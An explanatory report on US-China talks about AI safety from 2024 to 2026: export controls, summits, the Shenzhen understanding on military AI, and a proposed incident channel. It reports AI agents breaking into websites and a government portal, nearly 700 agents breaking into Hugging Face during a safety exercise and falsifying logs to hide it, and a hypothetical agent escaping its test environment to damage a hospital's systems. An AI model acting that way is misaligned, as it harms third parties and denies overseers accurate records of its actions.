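# International dialogue on AI safety between rival states and developers, and whether shared safety standards make it possible

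## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

International dialogue on AI safety means talks between governments, companies and scientists from different countries about how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Allies hold such talks without much trouble, but rivals find them hard, above all the United States and China, whose companies train most of the world's strongest AI models and whose governments compete to lead in the technology.

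The events of one week in November 2026 show most of what makes dialogue on AI safety between rival states difficult. On 16 November the US Department of Commerce widened its export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing access abroad, to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. The rule was expected to take effect on 19 November, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That day President Donald Trump was in Shenzhen, in southern China, for a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and a meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Before meeting Xi, he told the other APEC leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation'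 of AI in any form*. A day later his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The chip rule and the refusal of global regulation may have kept the understanding small. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains Xi's wish that AI always remain under human control but nothing about military decisions. Alternatively, American strength may have made the understanding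 possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told the news agency AFP before the summit that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve AI talks at all (published in The Straits Times as *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The dispute is over what makes safety talks between rivals possible: standards that both already share, security against each other, or simply the decision to start talking.

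### The risks both sides call common

The two governments agree more readily about dangers than about remedies. Four dangers come up again and again.

Cyberattack is a danger because a model that can find flaws in software can help somebody break into a power grid or a bank. The fear about biological weapons is that a model could give a small group expertise it would otherwise lack. Loss of control means that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, acts in ways its operators did not intend and do not stop in time. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A military accident could happen if an AI system in a weapon or a command post misjudged what it detected, or if machines acted too fast for anybody to correct them.

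"Common" fits some of these four risks better than others. Loss of control has the best support in both governments' statements. Xi spoke of human control in Shenzhen, and Bessent, in a speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A terrorist with an engineered pathogen would endanger Chinese and Americans alike, and neither government would gain from it. In cyberattack, however, each government is also a suspect. In the interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. AFP listed hacking and biological weapons among the risks of shared concern, and described military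 use as a potential flashpoint. So a risk can be common, in that it threatens both countries, even when each expects the other to cause it.

### Who deals with whom

Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that train the most capable models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; in China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Neither country's government is a single actor with a single plan. The division is easiest to see on the American side, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for the dialogue with Beijing and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those rules but played them down after Shenzhen. Differing views within the administration have also slowed work on a memorandum about preventing accidents between the two militaries, according to The Korea Times'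 *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

AI safety institutes are public bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China has a looser association of existing research bodies. If the United States and China exchange testing methods, staff at these institutes will have to compare them. Independent scientists can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit anyone to anything.

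States other than the United States and China have a stake in the dispute but little influence over it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the APEC meeting that the lack of global governance of AI posed an "enormous risk". Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil learned in November that they could get certain advanced chips only under an American licence, because American officials worry about who uses the chips there. Russia, a nuclear power with no frontier AI developer, is not part of the US-China dialogue on AI, though President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported.

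The phrase "cooperation on AI" covers at least three kinds of relation among states and developers, and different rules apply to each, though people often use it as if there were only one.

Two AI companies may agree to run the same test before they release a model, while still competing for customers and staff. If both are based in the same country, a court or regulator there can enforce the agreement.

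Some of this dialogue is between states, as when Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. No court can force either state to keep its word, so each has to consider what it would lose if the other cheated.

Companies also deal with foreign states. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia now faces American export law. OpenAI became a problem for the Australian government because of its agents.

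A promise made in one of these relations does not carry over into another. The Shenzhen understanding does not bind developers, and a developer's promise to test its models for dangerous knowledge of biology does not bind armies or intelligence services. Trouble can spread from one relation to another, however, for example if a company's accident led to a crisis between states. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagined AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure much as OpenAI's agents entered those websites. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

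### What counts as a shared standard

A shared safety standard is a rule or practice for building, testing or releasing AI that several developers or states say they follow, whether or not it binds them. Standards that meet this definition differ greatly in strength.

1. A statement of principle: two parties declare the same aim in general words. The Shenzhen understanding belongs here, since the governments, as TechRadar pointed out, still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.
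2. A voluntary commitment: a named company or state promises to do something definite, and nobody can force it to. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities of a model trigger which safeguards. The developer that wrote the framework can also rewrite it.
3. A technical standard: experts describe a procedure in enough detail that two laboratories that follow it get comparable results. For AI this might be a fixed way to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.
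4. A law: a legislature or regulator obliges developers to follow the rule and punishes those who do not. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers too, if they sell their models there.
5. A verified agreement: states bind themselves to each other and each has the means to check that the other complies. The United States and China have nothing of this kind for AI, and Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

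The ranking is a rough measure of how far a rival can rely on the standard. If China and the United States passed identical laws, each country's courts would enforce its own, and neither government could make the other's courts do so. A rival might then learn more from a careful technical standard that nobody has to follow, because its engineers could at least repeat the test.

Exchanging information about standards does not always create a shared standard. Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release. That would tell each side what the other does, but it would become a shared standard only if both then said they follow the same practice. Xi asked for more in July 2026, when he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges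 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

The grade of standard matters when someone claims that common standards must come before successful talks. If only a verified agreement counts, the claim is false almost by definition, since rivals must talk before they can sign one. If a statement of principle is enough, the claim is close to empty, because two governments willing to meet can nearly always agree on one. The claim is more substantive for the grades in between, especially voluntary commitments and technical standards, which developers can adopt before their governments have settled anything.

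### Talking, reassuring and checking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks (track 1) are between governments, such as the US-China dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September 2026. Semi-official talks (track 1.5) mix officials with private experts, as when serving diplomats join academics at a closed workshop and speak only for themselves. Unofficial talks (track 2) involve only private experts, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023.

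The White House calls the official dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, sets the two governments' texts side by side. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, because the president dislikes the older term, although elsewhere the word means a machine far more capable than any human being.

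A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting the rival's forces. For example, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid unsafe encounters between their forces, and neither side gave up a ship or an aircraft. The incident channel agreed in September is meant to serve a similar purpose for AI. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way for each government to alert the other to incidents that threaten national security. Its value depends on details such as whether the text defines an "incident", which might mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, raised both questions with AFP.

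Verification means checking that another party to an agreement is keeping it, as when inspectors from one country count the missiles at another's bases. Some things are much easier to count than others. The American chip rule requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that China may buy under licence. The rule is not an agreement, and American exporters check compliance by asking foreign data centres who their customers are. An inspector could in principle count 760 chips, but no outside observer can count how often an officer really weighed a machine's advice before approving it.

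### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic explanation of why a rival's precautions cause alarm. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and all of them can end up in more danger than before, although none wanted a fight.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If it does, each side gains by striking early and must fear that the other will. The second is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, but a tank division can defend a border or cross it. Even peaceful states arm against each other when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two postures apart. If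 defence has the advantage and the postures look different, a state can protect itself without frightening others.

AI does badly on the second condition, because a model that finds software flaws for an engineer who wants to repair them will also find them for an intruder. Specialists still disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence overall.

The November chip rule may be a case of the security dilemma. The United States restricted chip exports in the name of national security, and within days China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was pursuing "the strangulation of China", but in the same discussion he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. A balance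 that favours Washington is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Jervis's model, however, describes states that mainly want to be safe. If one state wants to dominate, the other's fear is justified, and better communication will not remove it. The parties to the dispute disagree about how much of the rivalry over AI is a security dilemma in this strict sense and how much is a conflict of aims.

### Three views

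Some people argue that common standards must come before negotiation, because rivals cannot bargain over a danger until they describe and measure it in the same way. They also argue that when developers already follow the same practices, their governments have something definite to agree on.

Others hold that security must come first, whether through a lead over the rival (how far ahead one country's best models are, measured in time), through verification or through deterrence. On this view, a state will restrain itself only when it could survive the other side's cheating.

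Still others want rivals to talk without waiting for either, because they think contact itself lowers the danger. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis arrives.

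## What the American and Chinese governments have agreed, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have been trying to meet regularly about AI since May 2024. More than two years passed between their first official meeting on AI and their second, and much of what they have agreed since then is to keep meeting.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to hold the first talks between their governments on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials of the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. Each government then published a readout, its own public summary of the meeting. The Americans wrote that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wrote that they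 had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. On the day of the meeting, the Biden administration also announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and computer chips.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post about the 2026 talks, described Geneva as a "setting up the table" meeting. When Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing in August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it had not taken place when Biden left office. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stall to the make-up of the delegations. They want each government to send senior officials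 together with people who understand the technology.

The only definite statement of the Biden years came when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their readouts. This changed little for Washington, since American policy already required a human in that decision, but China had not said as much in public before.

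The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that sorts radar signals or ranks possible targets for a commander could influence that decision without making it. Writers at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing call a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and think the two countries need to find red lines both can accept. The governments have not published any such red lines. Private experts have taken up the question, using the Lima statement as their starting point, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

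### From Beijing to the trade talks, May to September 2026

Official contact on AI resumed under Donald Trump as part of an effort to calm a trade war. The two countries had agreed to a tariff truce in October 2025, and in May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had also agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI.

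Bessent had already said he did not think China and the United States would be discussing AI at all if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the arrangements and then "roll those out to the world". His immediate worry was Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, and he expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was already working with the eleven largest American banks to patch weaknesses in their systems.

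Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, claiming that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, as Asia Times (2026) reported in July. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argued in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Xi wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Some of these accounts are compatible, since each government could believe that the other needed the talks.

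MacCarthy and Schonander advised in July that the new talks should be an exchange of technical practice, without negotiation. They recommended covering cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and leaving out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

The second official meeting took place on Sunday, 20 September, in New York, during the eighth round of the trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in talks with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The Geneva meeting was still the first on AI between the two governments. Neither side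 published minutes of the New York session, which the Commerce Ministry later described as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

Bessent and He already had their leaders' trust and a reason to meet often, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But they also negotiate over tariffs, so a quarrel about trade could stop the talks on AI, and neither man is a specialist in the technology. Bessent was also not neutral. Earlier that month he had told a committee of Congress that Chinese developers "distill" American models, meaning that they train their own models on the stronger models' outputs, and had called "distill" a polite word for stealing. In the same testimony, reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he described himself as the person who manages the relationship with China on AI.

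### The two texts of September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was also China's position. At the White House, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

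The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its version the next day. The central passages of the two texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, are almost parallel.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
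| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | The countries agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| The name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No confirmation; the Foreign Ministry "respects the US side's wording" |

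The American and Chinese texts differ slightly on dates, and a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Two days later, China's Commerce Ministry used a third wording, "before the end of November", reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets the American sentence as referring to the leaders' meeting planned for Shenzhen. On that reading, a conversation between Trump and Xi might itself count as the next exchange, with no technical session required.

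The difference over names is harder to judge. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "SI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted the Foreign Ministry as answering that China "attaches importance to" the American position, a courteous way of declining to adopt it. As long as "SI" means AI in general, the two texts cover the same things. If a later administration went back to the older meaning, a machine far beyond human ability, an American official could argue that a channel for SI incidents does not cover an ordinary program that breaks into a website. Defining the term would prevent this, but neither passage does so.

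The two passages also do not oblige anyone to test a model, disclose a capability or hold back a release. Bessent suggested that later rounds might settle how to respond to AI agents that escape control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, repeated on the same occasion that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, a position Washington does not share. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

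### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed, but so far it is mostly an intention. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. To work, it needs an agreed definition of an incident, a duty on companies to report incidents to their own government, a threshold for telling the other government, named contacts on both sides, and rules to protect sensitive information.

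Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes its test environment, gets into the network of a hospital in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and changes files there, causing the admissions system to stop working. This is plausible. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An OpenAI agent later entered an Australian government health data portal. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, mentioned both cases when it asked specialists how the channel might work.

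The hospital's engineers can see an intrusion from American servers, but not whether anyone ordered it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The Chengdu case is an accident, but in the first hours only the company can find that out. A definition that depended on intent would therefore exclude the cases in which a warning is most useful. It would be safer to define an incident by what people can observe, such as an agent entering a system without permission, and leave intent to the conversation that follows.

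The American government can warn China about an AI incident only if it knows the incident has happened. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, the company's lawyers might well advise it to wait, because admitting to an incident could bring lawsuits. If the agent has falsified its logs, the company may also be slow to learn what happened. In that case, Washington would first learn of the incident from a Chinese accusation.

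Once Washington knows, it has to decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, and gives the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked it by accident. In that case, the Americans would call as soon as they knew the agent was inside under Triolo's trigger, but only when the admissions system failed under Chan's. The lower threshold would give the hospital time to disconnect its machines, but it would also produce many calls about trivial intrusions, and officials may then pay less attention to later warnings.

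Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical staff to answer it, who could sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the Chengdu case, two engineers could probably do most of the work, since the hospital needs a list of accounts to block. Sisson added that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff also need to know whom to contact.

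The most useful message is also the most sensitive. To help the hospital, the Americans would have to explain how the agent got in, which might mean describing a flaw in software that American hospitals also run and have not yet repaired. They would also reveal something about what an unreleased model can do. China would have to say which of its systems had failed. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect such information. The governments could limit each notice to what the other side needs to stop the damage, though neither could check whether the other used the information for anything else.

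Even with all five parts in place, the channel would carry a claim without proof. As LaRoche pointed out, a government that had ordered the attack on the hospital could also call it an accident. A warning is fairly good evidence of an accident if it arrives before the hospital has noticed anything, since an attacker has little reason to announce himself, but it is much weaker evidence if it comes only after a complaint. The domestic reporting duty may therefore be the most important item on the list.

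The specialists VOA consulted before the November summit expected little of this to exist soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still saw value in the talks as a confidence-building measure. Sisson expected no major breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could be built on later. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home.

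### New York and Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to include the exchange of testing practices and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to a Reuters report on the speech, published in the Straits Times, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

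The channel was still not working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that senior officials had so far handled most contact directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That week the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groupings. The Commerce Department's rule on rented computing power came a day after the State Department announced the declaration.

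Trump and Xi then talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The fullest official account in Chinese is a dispatch by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). According to the dispatch, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as a field for more cooperation. The reporters kept Trump's term for his remarks but used the ordinary Chinese term for AI for Xi's. Both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The White House had not released its own readout when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after the summit.

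The understanding on military decisions rests on Bessent's word, because no written statement from the talks contained it, as VOA reported the following week. Bessent also described it in more than one way in a single CNBC interview, quoted by The Straits Times. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then spoke of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the others might not. Bessent also spoke of humans being involved, whereas the leaders at Lima spoke of human control. An officer who presses a button because a screen prompts him to is involved in the decision but may not be in control of it.

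The Lima commitment is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments wrote it down, but the Shenzhen understanding would cover much more if it held. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports its aim but told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also regretted that hardly anyone has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war.

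Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump went further than Bessent. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", shortly after he had rejected global regulation of AI in front of the APEC leaders. Neither he nor his staff explained what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. A day earlier, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, had reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears neither in the Chinese readout nor in Trump's reported remarks.

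It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Neither the Chinese readout nor the reports of what Trump and Bessent said afterwards mention a session of the dialogue. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents need not step into every dispute. By that standard, the channel's staff and rules would matter more than another meeting between the presidents. Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

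### Which conditions were present

The two governments took these steps under different conditions, and comparing them gives some evidence about what makes talks possible. The column on the American lead records what American officials believed about it.

| Step | Trade truce | Perceived American lead | Recent AI incident | Agreed technical standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
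| Lima, November 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, but alarm over Mythos | No |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Yes, then extended to 10 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, Hugging Face | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, Hugging Face and the Australian portal | No |

The two governments held a first meeting and agreed a statement of principle in 2024 without a trade truce. Regular talks may need one, since everything agreed in 2026 grew out of the trade negotiations. But talks may also help to sustain a truce. Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the truce would not have lasted until January if the two sides had not been talking. The truce's expiry will test the talks, as will the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of 3 November, which Guo said leaves Trump less room to deliver what he has promised.

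The record cannot show whether the talks depended on an American lead in AI, because American officials believed they had one at every step. Bessent may be right that Washington would not have talked if it were behind, but the record includes no case in which it was. He also had a political reason to present the talks as a product of American strength.

Incidents seem to have influenced what the governments agreed to more than their decision to meet. Trump and Xi agreed to government talks in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident channel came after the break-in and addresses that kind of event.

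No technical standard existed at any of the five steps, unless one counts general declarations that both countries had signed elsewhere. Rivals can evidently begin talks without one. So far the two governments have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a spoken understanding about military operations, and a channel that cannot open until engineers and officials on both sides agree on what counts as an incident.

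## Summits, scientists' meetings and company commitments that include both sides

Official AI talks between the United States and China lapsed after the Geneva meeting, but ministers, companies and scientists from both countries kept meeting in larger international groups. Both countries attended summits hosted by other governments, their companies signed the same list of commitments, and their scientists wrote joint statements. Most of the written AI safety standards signed by both Americans and Chinese come from these forums. How each forum chose its members also shows whether rivals had to accept a standard before they could take part.

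### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, over the objections of some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes this passage as an example of what the two countries have acknowledged together. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, all of them American partners, agreed with leading companies that governments would help test new models before release. This group did not include China.

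The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, widened that gap. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Declaration, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the signers in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China refrained from signing. Only the United States and its partners took part in the leaders' session, so China's absence from that text means little, but it was also absent from the ministers' statement a day later, which is more significant. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 nations and the European Union aimed to develop shared risk thresholds, meaning common levels at which a model's capabilities would count as a severe danger. They hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris, but no thresholds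 came out of it.

In Paris, in February 2025, China signed the final statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement had much less in it about severe risks than the earlier one that the United States had signed without China. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The American developer Anthropic, by contrast, called the summit a "missed opportunity" that had paid too little attention to security risks. It wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI and governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

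Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as supporters, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian reference page, later gave a total of 91. Wide support was easier to get because the declaration was not binding. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit, Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Companies at the summit promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that loss of control and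 national security had come up in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but had not reached the official outcome.

The summits' most useful joint product may be the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and a draft appeared at Seoul. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. The report sets out evidence and makes no rules, so a government could take part without conceding anything.

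### Military AI, the safety institutes and the United Nations

A separate series of summits deals with military uses of AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a short "call to action" on responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries including the United States endorsed a longer blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Support from the two strongest military powers declined as the texts became more detailed, although a change of government in Washington also contributed.

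The network of AI safety institutes has never included China. The governments behind the Seoul Declaration wanted their new institutes to cooperate, and the network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its staff run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which is how a technical standard usually starts. Three months later, during the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as China's counterpart to a safety institute, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation that also takes part in some of the dialogues. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that the Chinese government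 probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while its immediate priority at home remained economic growth.

China's participation is more secure at the United Nations. In 2024 it co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Dialogue's first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. By then the United States had turned against global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against the list of panel members. Every UN member may attend the Dialogue, so neither China nor the United States needs the other's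 approval to take part, but that openness also makes it a poor place to settle how to test a model for dangerous skills.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal gives sharing AI with developing countries the same weight as safety. China would host the organisation, and the United States would have to decide whether to join on China's terms.

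### Scientists and scholars

Private experts have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took part with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In their first statement the scientists called for coordinated global action and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024 they wrote that unsafe AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and deceiving its own developers or regulators. Further meetings followed in Venice and Shanghai.

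No government has adopted these red lines, but the statements are evidence that Chinese and Western specialists see the same dangers. The specialists described loss of control in the same terms while their governments were still arguing over export rules.

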